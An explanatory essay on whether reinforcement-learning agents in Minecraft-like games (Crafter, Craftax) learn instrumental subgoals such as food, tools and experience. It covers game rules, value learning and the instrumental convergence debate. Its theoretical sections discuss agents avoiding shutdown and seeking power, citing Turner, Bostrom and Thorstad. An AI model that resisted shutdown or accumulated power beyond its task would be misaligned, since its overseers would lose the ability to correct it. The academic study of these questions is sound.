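# Whether reward-trained agents in open-ended games like Minecraft acquire instrumental subgoals such as food, tools and experience

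## The question, the games and how the agents are trained

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does something its designers chose to reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that tended to precede reward become more likely. Researchers often use games as the environment, and Minecraft is a popular choice because it is open-ended. The player starts in a randomly generated world of blocks, with no set route and no single way to win. Almost nothing valuable is within reach at the start. The player has to gather wood to make a tool, use that tool to dig stone for a better one, and stay alive meanwhile, so most of the game is spent getting things that are useful only for getting other things.

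An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent pursues because it helps reach another goal. In Minecraft, the obvious candidates are food, tools and experience points, which players use to improve equipment. Does an agent that earns reward only for a distant achievement come to pursue them, and if so, in what sense?

Suppose researchers train an agent and reward it only for mining a diamond. Midway through an episode (one run of the game, from the start to death or a time limit), the agent has a stone pickaxe and a nearly empty hunger bar, and a cow stands ten blocks away. Killing the cow earns no reward, but the cow drops beef, which refills the hunger bar, and a fed player can heal and sprint. An agent that stops for the cow may therefore reach the diamond more often than one that walks past. If the trained agent does stop, a video of that episode would look the same under each of three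 explanations. The agent may have learned only a habit of hitting animals. It may have learned to estimate that things go better when it has food. Or it may have something that deserves to be called a goal, in which case it is fair to ask whether it would keep killing cows after food had stopped mattering.

### Food, pickaxes and experience points in Minecraft

How much the cow is worth depends on the game's rules, which are milder than the word "survival" suggests. The hunger bar holds 20 points. According to the wiki article *Hunger*, a player with 18 points or more regains a health point every four seconds. Natural healing stops below 18, and at 6 or fewer the player cannot sprint. At zero, the player loses a health point every four seconds, but starvation kills only on the Hard difficulty setting. The loss stops at one health point on Normal and at ten on Easy, and on Peaceful the hunger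 bar does not drain.

Actions drain the hunger bar by adding to a hidden exhaustion counter. Every 4 units of exhaustion remove one point, first from a hidden reserve (5 points for a new player) and then from the bar itself. Sprinting adds 0.1 units per metre, a jump 0.05, a landed attack 0.1 and breaking a block 0.005. Walking adds nothing. By these figures, a new player who only walked and dug could break 4,800 blocks before the bar lost its first point, while a sprinter would lose it after 240 metres. Healing adds far more, at 6 units per health point regained. After five or six points of healing, a new player's bar has dropped below 18 and healing stops until the next meal. Raw beef restores 3 points to the bar and cooked steak 8.

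So food in Minecraft mostly buys healing and speed. An agent that digs quietly for a few minutes and never gets hurt can ignore every cow it meets and lose next to nothing, and its indifference to cows would be no sign that it had failed to learn something. (The version of the game matters too. Before Java Edition 1.11, breaking a block cost five times as much exhaustion as it does now, and walking also cost some.)

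Pickaxes follow a much stricter rule. A block above the pickaxe's mining level drops nothing when it breaks, so the player gets no ore at all from it. The levels and durabilities here come from the wiki article *Tiers*:

| Pickaxe | Mining level | Blocks it lasts for | What it newly makes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 | 59 | stone, coal ore |
| Stone | 1 | 131 | iron, copper and lapis lazuli ore |
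| Iron | 2 | 250 | diamond, emerald, gold and redstone ore |
| Diamond | 3 | 1,561 | obsidian, ancient debris |

Each pickaxe takes three units of its material and two sticks, according to the Minecraft Wiki page on the pickaxe. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and so on back to collecting wood. An agent can skip parts of this chain, since some village chests contain an iron pickaxe and some villagers sell one, but an agent that starts with nothing and regularly collects diamonds must be getting iron pickaxes somehow. Because the pickaxe is nearly a precondition of success, learning that a successful agent made one adds little to learning that it succeeded. Eating is optional, so an agent that eats when eating helps and not otherwise gives better evidence that it has acquired an instrumental subgoal.

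Experience points are the weakest candidate. Players earn them as a by-product of other activities. According to the Minecraft Wiki article on experience, a player gets 1 to 3 points for killing a cow, 1 to 7 for breeding animals, 0 to 2 for mining coal ore and 3 to 7 for mining diamond ore. The points have no direct effect on the character, but players can spend them on enchanting equipment, or on repairing and combining items at an anvil. The strongest enchantments need level 30, which takes 1,395 points from zero, or about 700 cows. A player who dies drops at most 100 points and loses the rest.

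According to the how-to site Dummies, experience points usually help only later in the game, once the player has an enchanting table and an anvil. An agent rewarded only for getting its first diamond has little use for them, because that takes an iron pickaxe and no enchantment. It will collect some anyway, since the orbs that carry the points drift towards any player within about seven blocks. A rising experience counter is therefore not evidence that a trained agent is pursuing experience unless the agent also goes out of its way to collect it.

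### Crafter, Craftax-Classic and Craftax

Minecraft runs slowly, which is a serious problem for training by trial and error. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, got at most 133 game steps per second from MineRL, a research version of Minecraft, on one high-end desktop computer. Much of the closer study of trained agents therefore uses similar but simpler games.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the first of these, Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game on a 64 by 64 grid. The player sees only its inventory and the 9 by 7 cells around it, and chooses among 17 actions. It must keep up its health, food, water and rest. Unlike Minecraft's hunger bar, food, water and rest run down over time whatever the player does, and once any of them reaches zero, health starts to fall. Zombies, skeletons and lava also reduce health. The episode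 ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

Crafter has 22 achievements, and each pays +1 the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode. They cover

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, saplings and water;
- making a pickaxe and a sword in each of wood, stone and iron;
- placing a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant;
- defeating a zombie and a skeleton;
- eating a cow, eating a grown plant, and waking up after sleep.

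On top of this, every health point lost costs 0.1 and every health point regained pays 0.1.

The list of achievements makes instrumental subgoals harder to detect. Eating a cow is itself an achievement, so the agent is rewarded directly for the first cow of an episode, as it is for the first drink and every tool on the way to the diamond. Many of the Minecraft diamond experiments have the same feature because they use *milestone rewards*, which reward the agent for each intermediate achievement. The second cow is a better test because eating it unlocks no achievement. Its value comes from protecting the player's health and from the achievements the player can still reach by staying alive. The direct reward for health is small. The maximum is 9 health points, and falling from full health to death lowers the total reward by 0.9, which is less than a single achievement adds.

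Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which has nearly the same rules but runs at up to about 405,000 steps per second, against 1,580 for the original on the same machine. A researcher can run a billion steps of training in under an hour. After a billion steps, their agents reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting diamonds, which they did fairly often, and eating grown plants, which they did very rarely. Craftax-Classic can also give the agent the scene as a list of 1,345 numbers instead of an image. Food is one of those numbers, so a researcher can change it alone to test how a network uses it.

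The larger game, plain Craftax, adds eight floors beneath the surface, the last of which is a boss fight, and has 19 kinds of creature instead of 3. It has 65 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 depending on difficulty, and keeps the 0.1 for health. It also has experience points, which work very differently from Minecraft's. The player gets one for each descent to a new floor and uses it to increase strength, intelligence or dexterity. Extra dexterity lets the player go longer between meals, drinks and sleep. Experience points therefore change what the character can do, and how an agent uses them matters in a long game.

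### Reward, return and the critic

At every step of a game, the agent receives an observation (the image or the list of numbers) and picks an action according to a rule called the *policy*. In all the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network that starts with random settings, so the agent at first behaves more or less at random. After each action the environment returns a reward, which in these games is zero nearly all the time.

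Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with each one shrunk according to its delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number a little below 1. Matthews and colleagues used 0.99 in one set of their Craftax runs. The factor compounds with each step, so at 0.99 a reward of 1 counts for 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps away. Hafner notes that a sapling in Crafter can take many hundreds of steps to bear fruit. Discounting may partly explain why trained agents so seldom eat the fruit, though the exploration needed to discover this food source is probably another reason.

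The formula also gives a way to say when the cow is worth the trouble. Suppose that stopping for it delays the diamond by $d$ steps, and that the agent's chance of getting the diamond is $p_{\text{eat}}$ if it stops and $p_{\text{skip}}$ if it doesn't. Stopping yields the higher expected return when

$$\gamma^{d}\, p_{\text{eat}} > p_{\text{skip}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a detour of 20 steps, the left side shrinks by a factor of 0.82. An agent with a 40% chance of a diamond on an empty stomach should then stop only if the meal lifts that chance above about 49%. With a full hunger bar the meal lifts it by nothing, and the agent should walk on. (The percentages are invented; the point is that "food is useful" is a claim about a particular situation, and a well-trained agent's interest in cows ought to come and go with it.)

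Staying alive gets its value in the same way. Death ends the episode, so the agent loses every reward it could still have earned. Hafner gave Crafter no separate penalty for dying, and one is hardly necessary. Matthews and colleagues saw this effect in their early experiments on Craftax, when every achievement still gave a reward of +1. Agents that went down into the dungeons usually died quickly, so they learned to stay out. The designers had to raise the reward for harder achievements to get them to go back in.

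Nobody can compute the expected return exactly in a game like this, so many training methods estimate it with a second network, called the *critic*. Given an observation, the critic outputs a *value estimate*, its prediction of the discounted return from that point on if the agent keeps following its current policy. Most of the experiments in Craftax use proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO lets the agent play for a while and uses the critic to judge whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

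Nobody writes a goal into the agent directly during this training. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and a finished agent can play without it. An agent pursues something, in the modest sense used here, if it acts in ways that bring it about across varied circumstances. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is what it pursues for the sake of something else. The reward rule alone doesn't establish that a diamond-trained agent has the diamond as its final goal, though that is a natural guess about its policy. Seeking beef doesn't reveal an agent's final goal either, since food would help a castle builder as much as a diamond hunter. The general thesis that many different final goals call for the same subgoals is known as *instrumental convergence*.

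### Four senses of acquiring a subgoal

The weakest sense is *instrumental behaviour*, which means that the agent reliably does the useful thing. For example, when its food is low and a cow is near, it kills the cow and eats. Hafner saw behaviour like this in an agent trained for 50 million steps in Crafter. At night, when zombies multiply, it sometimes dug a cave and closed the entrance behind it with stones. Crafter rewards the first stone an agent places but has no achievement for building a shelter.

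*Learned value* means that the critic gives a higher value estimate when a useful resource is at hand. For example, its estimate should be higher for a hungry agent beside a cow than for the same hungry agent in the same field without one. If the cow raised the estimate just as much when the agent was full, the increase might only reflect that cows are found in places where the agent tends to do well for other reasons. Instrumental behaviour can occur without learned value. Crafter has a single action for interacting with whatever the player faces, so a programmer could write a three-line script that walks to the nearest cow whenever food is low and takes that action. The script would eat reliably without a critic. Learned value can also occur without instrumental behaviour. In PPO, the critic is used to evaluate actions during training but doesn't choose them, so it may assign a high value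 to being near a cow while the policy still walks past it.

An agent has a *represented subgoal* only if the internal activity of the network that acts includes a variable, such as one for "get that cow", that steers what the agent does next. Such an agent would keep pursuing the cow after it wandered behind some trees, and would turn towards the lake if a researcher overwrote the variable with "get water". An agent can have a good critic and good eating habits without any such variable, because its policy might be a large collection of reactions (cow to the left, food low, step left) that it works out afresh at each step. Matthews and colleagues trained agents with and without memory. An agent without memory cannot carry a subgoal from step to step, although it could in principle recompute the same one every time from what it sees.

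When people worry about instrumental goals, they usually mean a *persisting drive*, in which the agent keeps pursuing something when it no longer helps to earn reward. If the diamond agent were moved, without further training, to Minecraft's Peaceful setting, where the hunger bar never drains, hunting cows would waste time and, with discounting, lower the return. An agent with a persisting drive would keep interrupting its task to hunt, while one whose subgoal depends on hunger would leave the animals alone, however richly its network represented "get that cow" when the bar was low.

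An agent can have a drive without having a subgoal in all the other senses. Suppose training has left an agent with a crude reflex to go and hit any cow that comes into view. While food is scarce, this agent eats reliably, which is instrumental behaviour. On Peaceful difficulty it keeps hitting cows, which counts as a persisting drive under the definition. Yet its critic may have learned nothing about food, and its network need not represent any subgoal.

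## Why different goals would call for the same resources

The expectation that a game agent will seek food and tools comes from a general argument about goals, which does not depend on how the agent learned to play. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both held that we can predict some of an intelligent agent's instrumental subgoals without knowing its final goal. Bostrom listed five: staying alive, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. He argued that these would raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

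In Minecraft, food helps a player stay alive, a pickaxe is technology that gives access to resources, and experience points are a resource that players spend, so all three at least resemble items on Bostrom's list. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions a simpler case from Atari games, where avoiding death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and an agent rewarded only for satisfying its curiosity.

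### The pickaxe as a fork in the road

Turner and colleagues formalized part of the thesis using a finite Markov decision process, which specifies the states the world can be in, the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. They hold these fixed and vary the rewards attached to the states. They then ask which actions an optimal policy, one that earns the highest possible return, would take under most of those rewards.

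In a small example, an agent stands on an island with a single tree, which yields enough wood for a pickaxe or a hut, but not both. If the agent makes the pickaxe, it can then build a stone tower, build a stone bridge or pile up coal. Otherwise, it can only build the hut. Each of these four outcomes is an end state, where the agent stays and collects the same reward at every later step.

Now suppose that chance assigns a reward to each end state, independently and from the same continuous distribution. If discounting is negligible, whatever the agent earns on the way hardly counts, and the optimal policy heads for the end state that pays best. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, and three of them lie behind the pickaxe:

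$$P(\text{making the pickaxe is optimal}) = \frac{3}{3+1} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Counting gives the same answer without probabilities. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 over the four end states. The hut gets the 4 in 6 of them, and one of the three states reached through the pickaxe gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function, consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

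The result depends on the agent looking ahead. With a discount factor of zero, it would compare only the two possible next states, "pickaxe in hand" and "hut built". If their rewards were drawn at random from the same distribution, each would have the higher reward half the time, so the pickaxe would have no advantage.

Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state. Roughly, it is how well an optimal agent could do from that state onwards, averaged over the possible rewards:

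$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted return available from state $s$ under reward $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards on the island are uniform between 0 and 1, the hut has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Holding the pickaxe has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is no accident that 3/4 turns up again. A uniform draw falls below any number $m$ between 0 and 1 with probability $m$, so the chance that the hut loses to the best of the other three equals the average size of that best.)

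The general theorem covers forks of this kind, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. It requires that the agent maximise its average reward over an unlimited future and that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the action that leads to the larger set as favour the other. A related result holds at every discount factor but needs a stricter match between the two branches.

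Staying alive fits these conditions best. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a permanent "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to Pac-Man's score.

The theorem fits tools less well. On the island, making the hut rules out the pickaxe for good, but a real Minecraft world has plenty of trees, so a player who builds a hut first can make the pickaxe afterwards. The choice therefore isn't a fork in the theorem's sense. Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns where optimal agents end up, and they construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources.

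### Three objectives and two episode lengths

The theorem doesn't settle whether different goals call for food, tools and experience points, so the answer has to be deduced from the rules of the game. The table below covers three objectives, in which the agent earns a single reward for obtaining its first diamond, defeating the Ender Dragon (the boss that many players treat as the end of the game), or completing a modest wooden house. The episode lasts either ten minutes or several hours. The entries are deductions about what a competent agent should do and are not based on experiments.

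| Objective and episode | Food | Tools | Experience points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, ten minutes | Ignore: walking and digging barely drain the hunger bar | Seek: without an iron pickaxe or better, diamond ore drops nothing | Ignore: mining a diamond takes no enchantment |
| Diamond, several hours | Seek when low: falls and fights cost health, and healing uses up food | Seek, with spares: an iron pickaxe lasts 250 blocks | Ignore: building an enchanting table itself takes diamonds |
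| Dragon, ten minutes | Mostly ignore: time runs out long before food does | Seek: both the journey and the fight call for crafted gear | Ignore: no time to earn and spend enough of them |
| Dragon, several hours | Seek: repeated fights make healing valuable | Seek: weapons and armour decide the fight | Seek some: enchanted gear improves the odds, though players win without it |
| House, ten minutes | Ignore: the house is finished before hunger matters | Optional: bare hands can fell a tree, and an axe is faster | Ignore: no purchase speeds up the work enough |
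| House, several hours | Ignore: the extra hours add nothing once the house stands | Optional: the case for an axe depends on the size of the house | Ignore: same reason as in the short episode |

An agent cannot mine a diamond without a suitable pickaxe, so getting one first is worthwhile at any discount factor above zero, however long it takes. The case for each of the other entries is weaker.

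Food matters mainly in long episodes, except for agents that sprint a lot. A new player who sprints everywhere can cover only 760 metres before the hunger bar falls to 6 and sprinting stops. An agent that sprints across the surface looking for a cave might therefore need food within a few minutes, while one that digs straight down won't.

Experience points are worth seeking in only one of the six rows, and even there the agent doesn't need them. They would be a poor test of instrumental convergence in Minecraft, because an agent that understood the game perfectly wouldn't usually seek them.

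The objectives differ a good deal in what they require, and the wooden house requires almost nothing. Three hand-picked objectives can't show what "most" goals require. Food, tools and experience would all have looked marginal if the objectives had been decorating jobs, and essential if they had been boss fights.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them, and several philosophers have objected to that inference. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources on the way would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. Similarly,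 more wood, food and iron would be useful in some loose sense to the agent with the wooden house, but each trip to get them delays the house.

In a game, we can answer this objection case by case by comparing the delay with the improved chance of reward, as in the example of stopping for the cow. This comparison also helps with a related complaint in Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that instrumental convergence arguments need to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. For an agent in a game with a numerical reward, a natural candidate is that an action promotes the goal if its expected return is higher than that of the best alternative.

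Gallow's formal results are harder to reconcile with the fork. He supposes that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and he proves that in any one-off decision such an agent is just as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A. This seems to conflict with the 3/4, but the pickaxe is valuable because of the choices that come after it, and Gallow finds that random desires do favour acts that allow more choices later. They also favour keeping one's present desires and leaving less to chance. He finds no such bias towards survival or towards acquiring resources as such. Asked about a particular multi-stage decision in an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow replied that two biases compete. More plans involve gaining power, so one of them is more likely to be best, but those plans are less predictable, which counts somewhat against them. He had no idea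 which bias would be stronger. On the island nothing is left to chance, so only the number of plans matters, whereas a Minecraft cave is much less predictable.

Gallow's setting also differs from a game with a fixed reward because he lets the agent care about how an outcome came about, so it might prefer a world in which it never made a pickaxe. A fixed reward for a diamond is the same whatever the agent did beforehand. Gallow's assumption may well be right for a superintelligent agent in the real world, which is the case that interests him, but it doesn't describe this kind of reward.

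Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) it can bring about. If one choice leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with random final goals is strictly more likely to take it. Survival nearly always meets this condition, because a living agent can get whatever it would have got by dying if it chooses to do nothing, and it can also do other things.

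Few choices in a game are so one-sided, because getting one thing usually means going without another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible choices by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. The proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent that likes three outcomes and dislikes one gets a good outcome with certainty from the first option and with probability 5/6 from the second. A "hard to please" agent that likes only one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The two agents therefore choose differently, so an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't predict its choice from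 how much power each option gives.

The choice resembles one between armour, which protects against a particular bad outcome, and a better pickaxe, which raises the chance of a particular good one. An agent that earns reward only for a diamond gains nothing from any other outcome, so it should accept risks to its life that an agent content with almost any outcome would refuse. It should even give up survival, the best-supported item on Bostrom's list, if doing so made getting a diamond sufficiently more likely.

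### One reward and an imperfect learner

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims as Gallow and adds a stronger third claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He mainly aims to show that the leading arguments fail to establish this third claim. Nothing in Minecraft bears on that dispute, but two of his objections to the theorem also matter for game agents.

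One objection is that the result depends on how end states are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The island example has the same weakness. Suppose the player can paint the hut's door in any of ten colours, and each colour counts as a separate end state with its own independent reward. Then 10 of the 13 end states lie on the hut's side, and the chance that the best one lies behind the pickaxe drops from 3/4 to 3/13, or about 23%. No sensible reward depends so heavily on the colour of a door, but that point relies on knowledge about which rewards are realistic, and the counting argument was supposed to work without any.

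The other objection is that an agent acts on the values it actually has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled among the possible states. Thorstad describes an agent that assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to any of seven other states. Most ways of shuffling these values would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it wants to be shut down. This need not be luck, because training may have made the other arrangements very unlikely. Turner and colleagues partly concede this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the reward is not chosen at random from its shuffled versions.

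The objection is correct but matters little for an agent in Minecraft, because the designers chose one reward and anybody can work out what it requires from the rules of the game. A diamond agent needs an iron pickaxe because diamond ore drops nothing when mined with a weaker one, and this would be true even if no other goal in the game required an iron pickaxe. Counting over many goals matters again when researchers don't know what final goal the training produced. An agent trained on diamonds might have come to value shiny blocks or deep places. Researchers would then have only as much reason to expect it to make a pickaxe as they have to think those goals require one too.

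An optimal policy includes the pickaxe because it leads to the reward, even if no agent has ever made one, but a trained policy can include it only if training led the agent to it. This gap can be wide, as with the Craftax-Classic agents that very rarely ate a grown plant after a billion steps, although doing so provided food and counted as an achievement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that their proofs don't cover games like Minecraft and Crafter, where the agent sees only part of the world. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) have since built on Turner and colleagues' model in a paper about trained agents, though Thorstad thinks many of his objections should apply to such extensions too.

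### Agents paid for having options

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, tried something different: they made having options the goal. They trained agents in Craftax-Classic without any reward for achievements. The agents instead maximised *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. In the experiment, a *skill* is a way of behaving that the agent can select by a code $Z$. The empowerment of a state $s$ is the greatest amount of information that the choice of skill can carry about the states that follow, $S_+$:

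$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, I(Z;\,S_+ \mid S_0 = s)$$

If an agent can choose among eight equally likely skills, and each reliably leads to a recognisably different future, its empowerment is 3 bits. Its empowerment is zero if all eight lead to the same future or if the agent is dead.

Nobody can calculate this exactly in a game as large as Crafter, so Ji and colleagues estimated it with two policies. The first carries out skills, and it earns reward for making each skill easy for a classifier to identify from the state where the skill started and the states that followed. The second earns reward for reaching states from which the skills are likely to be easy to tell apart. In each episode, the second policy acts for the first 100 steps, then the first carries out a randomly chosen skill for the next 900.

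After at least a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier result for agents that explore without reward from the game was about 5.5. In the first phase of an episode, the agents collected wood and saplings, placed a crafting table and made simple tools. In the second phase, different skills led them to mine stone, build a furnace, plant saplings or fight. They dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, agents also learned to build a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies were nearby. Ji and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with examples from several training runs, but examples can't show how common the house was.

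They also compared these agents with agents that earned a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive, which learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. The paper reports this comparison in one sentence without figures, so readers can't tell how long either kind of agent lived. If the result holds up, it fits the pattern in the table. Survival helps with many goals, but an agent whose only goal is to survive may have little use for a furnace.

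The experiment is good evidence that materials and tools are useful for many things in Crafter. Agents with wood and a crafting table could do many recognisably different things, and they learned to reach such states without anyone naming wood as a target. The way Ji and colleagues measured empowerment weakens this evidence a little. They used 12 features of the inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent empowered over its health might learn skills for lowering it. Only changes to the inventory counted, which gave the agents a direct reason to fill it. They had no such direct reason to stay alive, but they had to survive to keep changing the inventory, so their survival is the clearer case of an instrumental subgoal.

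None of this shows that an agent trained on achievements would gather the same things. Ji and colleagues rewarded agents for being able to do many things, so having many options was close to the final goal itself. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents that seek resources as a means to some other goal. An agent rewarded only for obtaining a diamond gets no reward for having many options, and it will gather wood only if its training has connected wood to the diamond.

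## How reward for a diamond reaches the tools and the food

An agent that earns reward only for a diamond begins with no reason to prefer a tree to a patch of grass. Training connects the tree to the diamond mainly through the critic's value estimates. The usual method is *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton described in 1988. It moves the critic's estimate at each step towards its estimate one step later, without waiting for the episode to end.

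### Value spreads backwards

The update for a single step is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate for the situation at step $t$, $r_{t+1}$ and $\gamma$ are the reward and the discount factor as before, and $\alpha$ (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of each correction. The bracketed term is the *temporal-difference error*, which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic predicted and negative when it turned out worse.

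Take a stripped-down game in which the agent gets wood, makes a pickaxe, digs stone, gets iron and mines a diamond, with one step between each item and the next. Only the diamond pays, and it pays 1 and ends the episode. All the estimates start at zero, and the agent happens to complete the chain every time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates develop like this:

| Diamonds so far | Has wood | Has pickaxe | Has stone | Has iron |
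|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Very many | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the first episode, the early steps don't change the critic's estimates, because they earn no reward and lead to situations whose estimates are still zero. Only the last step produces an error. That error is 1, and half of it is added to the estimate for having iron. In the second episode, getting iron still earns no reward, but it now leads to a situation with an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for having stone rises to about 0.23. The value reaches wood in the fourth episode.

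The same errors also train the policy. When the agent makes its pickaxe in the fifth episode, the error is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.05, or about 0.18. The game has given no reward yet, but the training algorithm treats making the pickaxe as better than expected and makes it more likely. Once the estimates have settled, the errors along the usual route are zero, and only unusual events produce large ones. Dropping the pickaxe into lava, with no way to replace it, would produce an error of −0.81.

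The critic learns only that situations with a pickaxe tend to come before reward, not what the pickaxe is for. If the agent always picked a flower on its way to the first tree, holding the flower would gain value in the same way, and would lose that value only after the agent had tried going without the flower. So a high value estimate for an item is weak evidence that the item is useful, unless the agent has also played many episodes without it.

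Modern agents speed up the process by looking several steps ahead. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced one such agent, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. Their critic learns to predict a blend of short and long forecasts:

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, c_{t+1}\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big]$$

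The number $\lambda$ (lambda), which is 0.95 in DreamerV3, sets how much weight goes to what happened later rather than to the critic's next estimate. A second network, the *world model*, predicts what the agent would see and earn if it took certain actions. The policy and critic learn mostly from imagined sequences that this model generates, each about 16 steps long, which is less than a second of play at Minecraft's 20 steps per second. The critic therefore has to train on a great many sequences before its estimate at the first tree reflects the value of a diamond. Because the critic is a neural network, correcting its estimate for one hillside also changes its estimates for similar hillsides, which speeds up learning somewhat.

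The symbol $c_{t+1}$ in the formula is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once the agent has died. Every successful agent in the stripped-down game has held a pickaxe, so value has to propagate back through the states where the agent holds one. Food isn't a required step, but it gets credit because it affects how often the agent dies, which sets $c$ to 0 and removes all the value that would have followed.

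Suppose a hungry agent, whose wounds no longer heal, has a 1% chance of dying at each step, while a fed agent has a 0.1% chance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a diamond 100 steps away, the expected return is $(0.99 \times 0.99)^{100} \approx 0.13$ for the hungry agent and $(0.99 \times 0.999)^{100} \approx 0.33$ for the fed agent. A good critic should therefore assign being fed a value 0.20 higher, even though eating itself earns no reward. But the critic can learn this difference only by averaging over many episodes, including some that end in death, whereas a single successful episode is enough to start propagating value back towards the pickaxe.

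### How far the value reaches

Because discounting compounds, a distant reward can add almost nothing to the value of the early steps that made it possible. Suppose a Crafter agent is 9 steps from its first wood, 111 from its first iron and 712 from its first diamond, and each gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the wood is worth 0.91 at the start, the iron 0.33 and the diamond 0.0008. If the diamond were the only reward, the critic would have to detect a difference of less than 0.001 to learn that the first tree had any value.

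Two other Minecraft agents are useful for comparison with DreamerV3. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, described the older one in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the newer one, Dreamer 4, entirely on recordings. The table gives the present value of a reward of 1 under the discount factors these projects used and under 0.99, the discount factor from the Craftax runs.

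| Discount factor | Where it applies | 100 steps away (5 seconds of Minecraft) | 1,000 steps away (50 seconds) | 10,000 steps away (over 8 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | some Craftax runs | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.997 | DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | 0.74 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | VPT | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

The last column applies to diamonds. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find one. According to Baker and colleagues, they often spend more than 10,000 of those steps searching after they have made the iron pickaxe. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, a diamond that far off adds almost nothing to the value of the pickaxe.

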